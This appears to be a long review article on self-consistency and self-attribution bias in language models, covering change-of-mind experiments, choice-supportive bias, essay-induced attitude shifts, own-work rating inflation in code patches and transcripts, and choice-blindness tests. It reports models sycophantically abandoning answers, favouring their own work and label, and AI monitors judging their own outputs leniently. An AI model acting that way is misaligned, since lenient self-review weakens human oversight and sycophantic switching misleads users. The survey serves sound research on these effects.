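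The 2.58 is an average of ratios and hard to interpret exactly. An adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions provides no information and should cause no change, so the ratio is undefined in those trials. Kumaran and colleagues also report an easier measure to interpret, the confidence at which Gemma became more likely to keep a hidden answer than to switch. An ideal observer switches only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. Gemma's threshold was 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for one with 60% and 0.96 for one with 70%. The 0.77 threshold is the strongest evidence of overweighting, because that adviser should have had no effect.

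The result for agreeing advice relies on an ideal observer that treats the adviser as independent, but the prompt describes the adviser as trained on exactly the same dataset as the model. Two models trained on the same data would probably share many errors, so their agreement should raise confidence by less than the formula allows. Gemma may therefore have overweighted agreeing advice too, though by much less than opposing advice.

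One possible cause is training on people's ratings of a model's replies, which can make the model too ready to defer to whoever it is talking to (sycophancy). Kumaran and colleagues point out that simple deference should lead models to give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement. They suggest testing models that have not had this training. The wording of the prompt may also contribute, because a contrary answer followed by permission to change one's mind looks like a hint, and in ordinary conversation such hints often follow a mistake.

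Showing a model its earlier answer reduces switching after opposing advice much more in some models than in others. Gemma 3 12B switched less than half as often when it could see its first answer as when the answer was hidden. GPT-4o switched in 87.9% of trials with the answer hidden and 83.8% with it shown, even though it almost never changed a visible answer when the advice was neutral. So a model that is highly confident in an answer it can see may still change it when someone disagrees.

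### Which models showed the effect

Gemma 3 27B behaved much like the smaller 12B version. Seeing its earlier answer raised its confidence by 0.20 on average and lowered its change-of-mind rate by 16.7 points. It overweighted opposing advice more than the 12B version did, at 3.40 times the ideal change.

GPT-4o answered 93% of the original questions correctly, so the researchers made them harder by moving the false latitude to within 6.25% of the true one, which lowered its accuracy to 77.9%. On the harder questions, showing GPT-4o its earlier answer raised its confidence by 0.14 on average and lowered its change-of-mind rate by 15.3 points. The average understates the effect of the answer alone. Showing the answer raised confidence by 0.29 with neutral advice but by only 0.06 with opposing advice, which strongly swayed the model whether or not it could see its answer.

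The researchers could study only the choices of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, because OpenAI does not provide its raw scores. With 150 questions per condition, the model changed its answer in 42.6% of trials when its earlier answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was shown. This is weaker evidence of bias than the other models' results, because the second request may have left out the reasoning behind the earlier answer.

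A 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek did not fit the pattern. It scored near chance on the latitude questions, so the researchers instead asked it which of two five-digit numbers was divisible by 8, and it got 74.2% right. But it changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). The researchers concluded that it could not follow the advice and did not analyse it further. Its result is better treated as a failed test than as evidence that the model has no bias.

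The effect also appears beyond latitude questions. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B four-option versions of SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and fitted a statistical model to Gemma's final confidence. The coefficient for a visible earlier answer was about 1.35 in log-odds, enough to raise confidence from 0.70 to 0.90. Without refitting, the same statistical model also predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of mind on multiple-choice maths problems.

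None of the five language models is newer than early 2025. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 models, and the effect may be larger or smaller in them.

### Is "xx" a neutral baseline?

In the hidden condition with neutral advice, the model receives no new information about the latitude, so its confidence should match its first-turn confidence. The two matched almost exactly for Gemma 3 12B, but confidence fell by 0.08 for Gemma 3 27B and by 0.15 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's confidence differed by 0.29 between the shown and hidden conditions, so about half of that difference comes from the fall in the hidden condition and the rest from a rise in the shown condition.

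The placeholder could have caused this fall. The original question includes a warning that answers outside a fixed format will be scored as wrong, but the next turn contains "My answer is xx", which breaks that format. If this makes the model less confident, the hidden condition is a poor baseline, and the inflation should be measured from the first turn instead, which gives 0.14 for GPT-4o.

The fall could also be a selection effect. A model's scores shift a little with the wording of the prompt, so its first answer will tend to be the option that the first wording happened to favour. A second prompt with different wording will favour that option less on average, even if nothing has cast doubt on it. This would lower confidence in the shown condition too, so the visible answer would have had to offset that drop as well as produce the rise, and the full 0.29 would be the right estimate of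 its effect.

The data cannot separate these explanations, so GPT-4o's inflation could be between 0.14 and 0.29. Testing other placeholders would help, such as an empty turn or a line stating only that the system has recorded an answer. Under either explanation, the visible answer still inflates confidence, since all three models ended up more confident than at the first turn. The main finding, the difference in change-of-mind rates, is less certain because any disruptive effect of "xx" would add changes in the hidden condition.

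### Could the model be copying?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma simply repeats the letter it sees. If it did, it would rarely change a visible answer, and the score for that letter would rise whatever the question. They asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and in one condition they always replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted answer in 74.5% of trials, averaged over all kinds of advice, and its real answer in 8.8%. The researchers infer that the model rereads the question and does not merely copy.

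This rules out copying that ignores the question, but not a pull toward the visible letter that competes with the model's knowledge, because the even-number task is so easy that knowledge would outweigh the pull. Suppose a letter gains five points of raw score just by being in the context. On a latitude question where b leads by 2.8 points, seeing b would increase the lead to 7.8 and the corrected confidence from 0.70 to 0.91, about the rise Gemma showed. On the even-number task, the right option might lead by 12 points. A planted wrong letter would cut that lead to 7, and the model would still correct the mistake nearly every time.

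This control could therefore miss a pull strong enough to cause the entire effect. Gemma also kept the planted answer in about a quarter of trials, a high rate for a task it otherwise gets right every time. A stricter test would plant wrong answers to the latitude questions and check whether the model's confidence in them rises as much as its confidence in its own answers.

The next control tests whether Gemma favours its earlier answer simply because that answer is in the context. Gemma has to retrieve a real city's latitude from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The researchers therefore invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the earlier answer were in the context. Gemma got 76.0% right, almost the same as on real cities. It changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when the earlier answer was hidden and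 17.2% when it was shown.

The bias clearly remains, but the paper is inconsistent about its size. The main text reports no significant difference from the original experiment, while a figure caption describes the bias as significantly smaller. The control also equalises where the two kinds of information are located, but not how easy they are to use. Finding one city among 400 is hard enough that Gemma got a quarter of the questions wrong, while reading "b" a few lines up is trivial. A model that favours whichever information is easiest to use would still show the bias.

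### When the answer belongs to another model

In the most informative control, the user message attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The adviser became a third model, and the message invited Gemma to change the other model's answer. Gemma changed it in 31.3% of trials when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown. The difference was not significant, and showing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it.

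This result is stronger evidence against simple copying than the even-number task, because the questions were as hard as in the main experiment and the letter was still visible. If the model had just been copying the letter, changing the description of the letter's source should not have mattered. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency, like that of Stocker and Simoncelli's observer, and applies only to the model's own answer.

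However, the new prompt changed more than the author's name. It listed the other model's accuracy as unknown, while the main experiment gave no accuracy for Gemma's first answer. Gemma was also asked to revise another model's answer, which may encourage changes in a way that an offer to revise its own does not. A well-calibrated model should give some weight to a similar model's answer. Gemma seems to have given it none, although in the main experiment it often switched to the answer of an adviser that was right only half the time. A general tendency to trust itself over others doesn't easily explain this contrast, which suggests that Gemma is very sensitive to how the prompt introduces each answer.

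The published result for this control is also a rate of changed answers, not a measure of confidence. In the main experiment, showing Gemma its answer raised its confidence even when the advice agreed with that answer and Gemma almost never changed it, so confidence can change when the change-of-mind rate barely does. The safest reading is that describing an answer as another model's greatly reduces Gemma's tendency to stick to it. Experiments that vary only the stated source are needed to test whether authorship alone has the same effect.

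### Memory and evaluation after a choice

In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted two kinds of human experiment to test whether making a choice also changes how a model describes the options. Multiple-choice answers make confidence easy to measure, but they do not show this effect.

The first experiment followed Henkel and Mather's work on memory. Seventeen models each chose one option from each of five pairs, with ten good or bad features listed per option. Later in the same conversation, the models had to say which option each feature belonged to. The correct answers were still in the context, so a model that read it perfectly would have made no errors. But most models were more accurate about the good features of options they had chosen than about those of options they had rejected. Larger models in a family were usually less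 biased, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

The GPT models also assigned bad features to the chosen option. That looks less like favouritism than a general tendency to name the chosen option, which the conversation has mentioned again as the choice. Even the standard pattern could arise without the choice causing it. A model that misreads the list and credits a good feature to the wrong car is more likely to choose that car, and more likely to make the same mistake when asked again. Because the choice stayed in the conversation throughout, the experiment cannot distinguish this shared error from a bias that the choice created.

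*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, measured the difference in how four models attributed good features to chosen and rejected options. The difference was 0.32 for GPT-4o mini, 0.12 for GPT-4o, 0.07 for Qwen3-235B and 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1. Extra training on 2,500 examples, including pairs that assess the same feature once in a chosen option and once in a rejected one, reduced the difference to 0.07 or less in every model. Prompting was less reliable, and one prompting method, counterfactual debiasing, raised DeepSeek-R1's difference from 0.06 to 0.49.

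Zhuang and colleagues' second experiment avoided memory by having one agent comment on another's decision. First, a model chose between two candidates for a job, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features assigned at random. A second agent then received the descriptions and the decision, and had to comment on the neutral features. GPT-4o scored how favourable each comment was, from −5 to 5. For all 19 models, the comments on rejected candidates were negative on average, while those on chosen candidates were mostly neutral or positive. The same pattern appeared in four other settings, including healthcare and public policy. Among 284 university-educated people who did a version of the task, the average scores were 2.11 for chosen candidates and −2.17 for rejected ones, a wider gap than many of the models produced.

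The most relevant test here added the words "by you" to the prompt. When the prompt said that a candidate "was chosen", the comments scored 2.30 for the chosen candidate and −1.6 for the rejected one, a gap of 3.9. When it said "was chosen by you", the gap grew to 5.8. The second agent had not made the choice, so the increase comes from a false statement about authorship, much like the one Henkel and Mather gave their misinformed participants. But two-thirds of the larger gap was there without that statement. Being told that anyone has chosen a candidate may be enough for a model to write comments that justify the decision. This could be a reasonable interpretation of the task, and it need not mean that the model would rate the chosen candidate as more likely to be the better one.

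### Attitudes after a "freely chosen" essay

Psychologists have also found that people who argue for a position they do not hold often shift their opinions toward it, especially if they believe they volunteered. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested GPT-4o for this effect using essays about Vladimir Putin.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote 50 favourable essays about Vladimir Putin, 50 unfavourable ones and 50 on the normal distribution. The researchers then told the model that the next task was unrelated, asked it to disregard the essay and give its true view, and had it rate Putin on four seven-point scales. It rated him higher after writing a favourable essay and lower after writing an unfavourable one. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), its ratings of his overall leadership were 1.5 points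 higher after the favourable essays than after the unfavourable ones.

The second experiment, with 900 runs, varied whether GPT-4o had a choice. In some runs, the researchers told it which kind of essay to write, favourable or unfavourable. In others, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful. On a standardised scale, the difference between the ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one. The researchers also had Claude 3.5 score the essays for quality and positivity. Adjusting for those scores did not noticeably shrink the effect of choice.

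About three-quarters of the shift thus occurred when the model was given no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift may be a "context window effect", in which favourable text makes later text more favourable. They argue that this cannot explain why choice increased the shift, and describe the increase as an analogue of human selfhood. They also call the effect sizes enormous by human standards, but that comparison is misleading because repeated runs of one model probably vary much less than different people's opinions.

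In a published letter, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues objected that a model's output depends on all the text in its context, whoever wrote it. They repeated the first experiment three times, with GPT-4o either writing the essay or receiving it in the user's message. In both cases, the ratings shifted in the direction of the essay. This is good evidence that an essay can sway the model even if the model didn't write it, but because they repeated only the first experiment, their results don't explain the effect of choice. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they offered new data that they say invalidate the letter's evidence.

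The dispute is partly about what it means for text to influence a model "whoever wrote it". A statement of who wrote an answer is also text in the context, and in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment it made a large difference. An essay also differs from a one-letter answer because it contains arguments that can shift a rating whoever is named as the author. In neither GPT-4o experiment does the model write the essay and then rate Putin with the essay deleted. That condition would show how much of the shift depends on the essay still being in the context.

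## Experiments that change who appears to have written the answer

The dispute over GPT-4o's essays is partly about whether a text's apparent author matters in addition to its content. Researchers can test this by keeping the text the same and changing the cue to who wrote it, either by moving the text to a different position in the conversation or by adding a statement such as "you wrote this". Changing the position usually has the larger effect, but both methods change more than the apparent author.

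### One answer in two turns

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open-weight models MMLU questions with an answer already filled in. In one version, the answer was in the assistant turn, as if the model had just replied, and the user then asked whether it was correct. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the answer. The models rated all four options for each question in both versions.

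All six models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant turn, on all three measures of confidence. The average rise was 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for stated percentages and 0.268 for phrases such as "somewhat high". A model's apparent bias depends heavily on the measure. Qwen3 30B's confidence rose by 0.07 with P(True) and 0.46 with phrases, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose by 0.11 with P(True) and about 0.03 with phrases.

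The average rises were mostly smaller, between 0.08 and 0.20, on three other tests: school maths problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without the answer options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, also showed ownership bias on MMLU, with rises of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22 on the three measures.

The percentage prompts varied the answer's label as well as its position. The model had to rate its confidence that "your answer" was correct when the answer was in the assistant turn, and that "the answer" was correct when it was in the user turn. The 0.181 therefore combines the effects of position and label.

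The averages are also a poor guide to the answers models actually give, because a model picks one option per question and three of its four ratings are for letters it would not have written. The gap was widest for some of the wrong answers, which models correctly gave a confidence near zero in the user turn but up to 0.60 in the assistant turn.

The inflated confidence may come from a habit that is reasonable in ordinary use. Llama 3.1 8B gets 69% of these questions right, so a letter in its assistant turn is ordinarily right 69% of the time. The experiment plants each option once, so the letter is right only 25% of the time. A model that has learned to treat its past answers as usually right would treat the planted answers the same way and look badly calibrated. This would still be an error, because the model can see the question and the options and judge them again. But the error may be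 much smaller for real answers than for planted ones. Checking this would require the results for only the option that each model would have picked.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that sycophancy should have produced the opposite result, since a model that defers to users would be more confident in a user's answer. Their result is good evidence that deference is not the main influence on these ratings. But the user in these prompts never endorses the answer. The message reads like an exercise for the model to mark, and people who ask someone to check an answer often suspect that it is wrong. Part of the gap could therefore come from the user turn lowering confidence rather than the assistant turn raising it. The experiment can't separate these effects because it has no neutral position for comparison.

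### Presenting the answer as user input

The researchers propose that developers measure a model's confidence in its answer by copying the question and answer into a user message and asking for the confidence there, which requires no retraining. In the MMLU experiment, calibration error was lower with the answer in the user turn than in the assistant turn, by 0.098 with P(True), 0.179 with percentages and 0.261 with phrases.

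Most of this improvement probably comes from lower confidence in all the options, right or wrong. One option in four is right, whichever turn it appears in, so if a model is overconfident at every level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus 0.25. A fall in confidence then reduces the error by the same amount. This almost exactly matches the results for the two verbal measures, where confidence fell by 0.181 and 0.268. Subtracting a fixed amount from every reported confidence might have worked about as well. An AUROC would show whether the models also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the researchers measured only calibration error and Brier scores.

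Moving the answer to the user turn also leaves a good deal of overconfidence. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total averaged over the models was between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the assistant turn, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user turn.

Instruction tuning also harmed calibration more than the chat template did when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models directly for their confidence. Tuning raised the calibration error in all 18 combinations of model and measure. Adding the chat template raised it further in 12 and lowered it in six. For Gemma 3 4B, tuning alone raised the error on P(True) from 0.02 to 0.58, and the template raised it to 0.65. The researchers report that moving an answer to the user turn brought calibration to about the level of the base models,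 even though this does not undo the changes that training made to the weights.

### Software patches that a model rates in place

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) did measure discrimination. It tested ten models on several kinds of work, including patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that check whether a fix works. The models rated each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale, in one of three formats. In the neutral format, the patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the second, it appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote a patch and rated it in the same reply.

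The AUROC was 0.99 in the neutral format, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier assistant turn, and 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same reply. Given a working patch and a failing one, the model therefore ranked them in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in the neutral format and 11 times in 100 in the same reply.

These figures come from one model, which Khullar and colleagues identify as GPT-5 in one place and Claude Sonnet 4 in another. An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a model that reads code without running it, so many of the failing patches were probably easy to spot. The loss could be larger or smaller with subtler errors.

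The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. The ratings of working patches may have risen less because they were already near the top of the scale. This uneven rise is more harmful than the general rise that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured, because subtracting a fixed amount from the ratings would not correct it. It is also better evidence for presenting work in a user message, since doing so here helped the model tell working patches from failing ones.

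The effect depended on who actually wrote the patch. When the researchers placed another model's patches in the assistant turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. They use this to rule out the simpler explanation that the neutral prompt just sounds more demanding, which should lower ratings of any patch, whoever wrote it. The model's general preference for its own style can't explain the result either, because the neutral format contains the same patch in the same style. The inflation seems to require both a position that implies authorship and text that the model did write.

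Khullar and colleagues conclude that the models somehow recognise their own work. Another possible explanation is that a model judges a different model's patch more severely because it looks out of place in the assistant turn, which would cancel any benefit from the position. In a test with essays that the judging models had not written, seven of the ten models rated an essay as more harmful when the format implied that they had written it. For Gemma 3 27B, the shift was 2.42 points out of ten. A developer who tests an AI monitor only on other systems' work may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own.

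The multiple-choice version of the experiment used Brehm's procedure of rating, choosing and rating again, which can produce the artefact Chen and Risen described. But Khullar and colleagues' baseline also included a choice and a second rating, and left out only the reminder that the choice was the model's own. The artefact should therefore affect both conditions and largely cancel out when the two are compared. Models still favoured the option they had chosen, though the bias was weaker and less consistent than on code.

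Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its rating. The researchers kept patches with security flaws in the neutral format and told the model that it had written them, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings across the three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The same models' ratings shifted much further when they judged their own patches in place.

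The researchers also varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could spend on hidden reasoning before it rated the security of a patch, and found no consistent change in the bias. In a few cases, the bias weakened with longer reasoning. They suggest this happened because the reasoning behind the patch had dropped out of the conversation, leaving the model with less of its own work to recognise.

### Labels that leave the position alone

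Labels have had clearer effects where there is no right answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. They used this method to get material with no writing style. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

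The models first rated every selection with no label. For each judge, the researchers then formed 40 pairs, each containing one of the judge's own selections and a selection by another model that had received almost the same rating from the judge. The judge rated each selection in the pair twice more, once labeled "your own selection" and once credited to "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

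The judges rated a selection 0.43 points higher on average when it was labeled as their own. Whether it really was their own made no measurable difference (0.02 points), and a true label raised ratings no more than a false one. The selections carried some trace of their source, but the ratings showed no sign that the judges used it. A statistical classifier could identify the model behind a selection about half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance.

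Compared with the unlabelled ratings, the own-work label raised scores by about 0.15 points on average across the ten judges, and the other-model label lowered them by about 0.28. About two-thirds of the gap is therefore a penalty for work labelled as another model's, and only a third is inflation of work labelled as the judge's own. The judges differed a good deal. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own and barely changed them for work labelled as another's, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another's and barely changed them for work labelled as its own. Six of the ten judges raised scores under the own-work label and lowered them under the other-model label.

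The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that the models had written, after a separate model had rewritten them all in one style. Labelling the proposals as the model's own work raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. It raised novelty scores by 0.24 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. General favouritism would not lower any score, so the label may also lead the models to apply what they have learned about the typical strengths and weaknesses of AI-written proposals.

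Anthropic uses Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models' behaviour, so it has reason to measure how authorship labels affect their judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a model reads a transcript and scores how safely an AI agent behaved. The prompt attributes the transcript either to Claude or to another company's model. A smaller model that is not among the judges actually wrote all the transcripts, so that the judges would not recognise their own work.

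Claude Haiku 4.5 scored transcripts more leniently when told that Claude had written them, especially when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) reminded it that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of four variants of the test. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 and not statistically significant.

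Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 repeats the test. Opus 4.7 had a small but significant bias, which reached 0.4 points in one variant, and Opus 4.8 had no detectable bias. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published a month later, lists no such evaluation.

Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7 fit well with those of Chae and colleagues, who found a gap of 0.30 points between the two labels for that model on their seven-point scale. But a model could score zero on Anthropic's test and still have a large self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues found the most inflation when the judge was rating its own work and that work appeared in its assistant turn, and the transcripts in Anthropic's test meet neither condition.

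### Assigned identities

A label such as "Claude wrote this" signals the model's own authorship only if the model connects the name with itself. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that models do not always make that connection. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two AI names after each. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 answered in their own favour 87% to 98% of the time.

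When the researchers reached GPT-4o through the developer interface, the preference vanished, with 51% to 53% of answers in its favour. This is probably because the website adds a system prompt telling the model it is ChatGPT, and the developer interface does not. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not reliably identify themselves. When asked "Which version of Claude are you?", both replied that they were Claude 2.0.

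The researchers then used one line of the system prompt to tell each model which model it was. GPT-4o favoured the name it was given in more than 90% of its answers when told that it was ChatGPT, and in more than 99% when told that it was Gemini or Claude. Gemini 2.0 Flash also switched its preference when told that it was Claude, but showed no clear preference when told that it was ChatGPT.

The assigned identity also affected simulated business decisions, though by much less. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave a job candidate who praised GPT a rating of 5.17 and one who praised Gemini a rating of 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. In 20 of 24 such comparisons, which involved job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity.

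These experiments measure preference for a name or a company and do not involve an answer that could be right or wrong. A system prompt is also an instruction, so a model told that it is Gemini may be acting the role, and a company's assistant would plausibly praise the company's products. The study does establish that a label naming a model can fail because the judge does not recognize the name as its own. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by using the words "your own".

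### False statements about an earlier choice

Telling a model that it wrote something is a weak cue in most of these studies. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) presented the model with a stronger claim, that it had preferred the option it rejected. The design adapts Johansson and Hall's choice-blindness experiments, which used photographs.

Wu first ran a version with people. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one in each pair. On four of the trials, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their selection, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Participants failed to report 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Some had probably noticed without objecting, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, many of them only in a questionnaire at the end.

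Wu then gave 200 pairs of replies to 15 language models. After a model had chosen, say, Response B and explained why, the user wrote "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. Models were more likely to accept it if their first preference was weak.

The contrast with people is less impressive because the participants had to remember their choice, while the models could catch the error just by rereading their earlier reply in the conversation. In a variant where the first reply contained only the choice and no explanation, acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the 15 models. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement. So some models seem to rely on their earlier explanation to catch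 the error, while others can do so from the choice alone, perhaps because they compare the two replies again.

In a third condition, the user described the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The 13 models for which Wu ran this condition properly gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. Most of these models could accurately report their choice but still abandoned it. GPT-4o behaved similarly in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, where it almost never changed a visible answer until an adviser opposed it. An acceptance in the choice-blindness condition could also reflect politeness toward the user rather than a misreading of the record.

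### Why position moves ratings more than a label

The apparent conflict between these studies is partly about the size of the effect. Labels do change ratings, but usually by a small part of the scale. The table shows the average shifts as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible ratings. The comparison is only rough because the tasks and models differ.

| Study | What changed | Shift |
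|---|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, six open-weight models | Position: assistant turn or user turn | 16–27% |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Position: assistant turn or user turn | 8–22% |
| Chae and colleagues, story ingredients | Label: own or another model's | 7% |
| Chae and colleagues, research proposals | Label: own or another model's | 2% |
| Khullar and colleagues, software patches | Label: own, another model's or none | usually under 5% |
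| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Label: Claude's or another model's | up to 4% |

Khullar and colleagues describe the effect of a label as very weak, while Chae and colleagues present it as a distinct source of bias, but their numbers are fairly close. The kind of task probably explains some of the remaining difference. A patch either works or doesn't, which limits how far a label can move a sensible rating. A judge rating the originality of a list of story ingredients has no definite answer to check against and little information besides the label.

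Training may explain why position has the stronger effect. Developers train chat models to write the text in assistant turns and to keep their replies consistent with what they have already written there. But a model may have reason to doubt a user's statement about who wrote the text. Most of the models in Wu's experiment rejected a user's false statement when it contradicted their own earlier reply.

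Moving an answer between the user turn and the assistant turn also changes what the user seems to want. An answer in the user turn carries an implied request to check it, so a critical reply is helpful. A question about an answer in the assistant turn could be a request for reassurance, an explanation or a correction. A model that responds to these implied requests could therefore rate the same answer differently in the two positions without favoring its own work. The sycophancy argument does not rule out this explanation, because such a model would be responding to the user without agreeing more with the user's answer.

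The studies of position also seem to disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found large rises for letters that the models would not have chosen, while Khullar and colleagues found that the effect often disappeared for patches that another model had written. Text length may explain the difference, because only position indicates who wrote a single letter, while a patch of many lines has a style that can contradict its position. Model size may matter too, since Khullar and colleagues saw larger shifts in smaller and open-weight models.

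Labels generally had weak effects, but Gemma 3 12B stopped favouring the visible answer when Kumaran and colleagues' prompt credited it to another model. Labels may cancel the effect of position more easily than they create an effect of their own. However, that prompt also changed the task from reconsidering the model's own answer to revising another model's.

To separate the effects of the two cues, an experimenter would have to test all four combinations of them. The same answer would appear in either the assistant turn or the user turn, labeled either "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this", and followed by the same question. If confidence stayed high when an answer in the assistant turn was labeled as another model's, the position itself would be the cause. If that label lowered confidence to the level seen in the user turn, apparent authorship would be the better explanation.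 None of these studies reports all four combinations.

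## Confidence before and after answering, and where the network computes it

The authorship experiments measured confidence when an answer was already in the model's context. Other researchers ask a model for its confidence twice, once before it answers and once after. If confidence rises, the visible answer may have inflated it, but working through the question may also have given the model new information.

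### A forecast and a verdict

Finlay and colleagues trained two models to forecast their success rate on a problem before reasoning and to rate their confidence in the particular answer afterwards. During training, a model attempts each maths problem 32 times. If 20 attempts succeed, the target for confidence before reasoning is 20/32, or about 0.63, in every attempt. The target afterwards is 1 in the 20 successful attempts and 0 in the other 12. When the researchers swapped the two targets, calibration worsened on all three tests that differed from the training problems.

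The trained models revised their confidence in response to their own work. On one problem about the spread of flu, the smaller model started with a confidence of 0.80, then found that no whole number fitted its equation. It guessed 14, which was wrong, and lowered its confidence to 0.30.

Finlay and colleagues report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting those averages by accuracy gives the overall change for the smaller model (7 billion parameters) and the larger one (30 billion):

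| Model | Test | Before | After | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Maths problems | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 7B | TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 30B | Maths problems | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 30B | TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

If confidence were calibrated both before and after answering, each average would equal the accuracy. The smaller model's confidence on TriviaQA rose by 0.12, but only the first 0.04 brought it closer to the model's accuracy, so about two-thirds of the rise was unjustified. The larger model's confidence fell after answering on all four tests, because its forecasts before answering were far too high. Those forecasts averaged between 0.88 and 0.94 on every test, including one where the model got only 5% of the answers right. A model's confidence therefore doesn't always rise once it can see an answer, at least in models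 trained to report their confidence.

### Answers to single questions

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) took both readings from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open-weight models, none of which had this special training. The first prompt told the model not to solve the problem, only to consider how hard it was and what might go wrong, and then to give a percentage. The model then answered. The last prompt told the model that it had already answered the problem and asked for the probability that its answer was correct. The questions covered factual recall, logic and maths, with 1,800 on each.

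The second reading was usually slightly better. In maths, the open models' average calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.28 and their AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.62. For the two proprietary models, the error fell from 0.29 to 0.21 and AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Kale concludes that maths benefits most because a long solution exposes information that the question doesn't contain.

That conclusion depends heavily on one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's maths AUROC rose from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.79, while GPT-5.4's rose from 0.72 to 0.75. In the open models, AUROC rose by about 0.05 on factual questions and 0.03 in maths. There were exceptions, such as Claude's AUROC on logic questions, which fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

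The calibration errors are harder to interpret. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a test. A model that is usually right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence would look overconfident by 30 points on a test where 65% of its answers were right. Calibration error also doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, so it could drop after answering whether confidence rose or fell. The AUROC results don't depend on the share of right answers, and they are better evidence that producing an answer gives a model useful information about it.

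### Coding agents that forecast and review

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in software work. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software issues whose fixes average 107 lines across four files. Three models each attempted the tasks, and new agents running on the same model estimated the chance of success. One agent made its estimate after exploring the code but before any attempt. Another reviewed the finished patch, and a third did the same but was instructed to look for bugs first. The agents could read files but could not run the tests.

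| Model | Actual success | Forecast | Review | Bug-hunting review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

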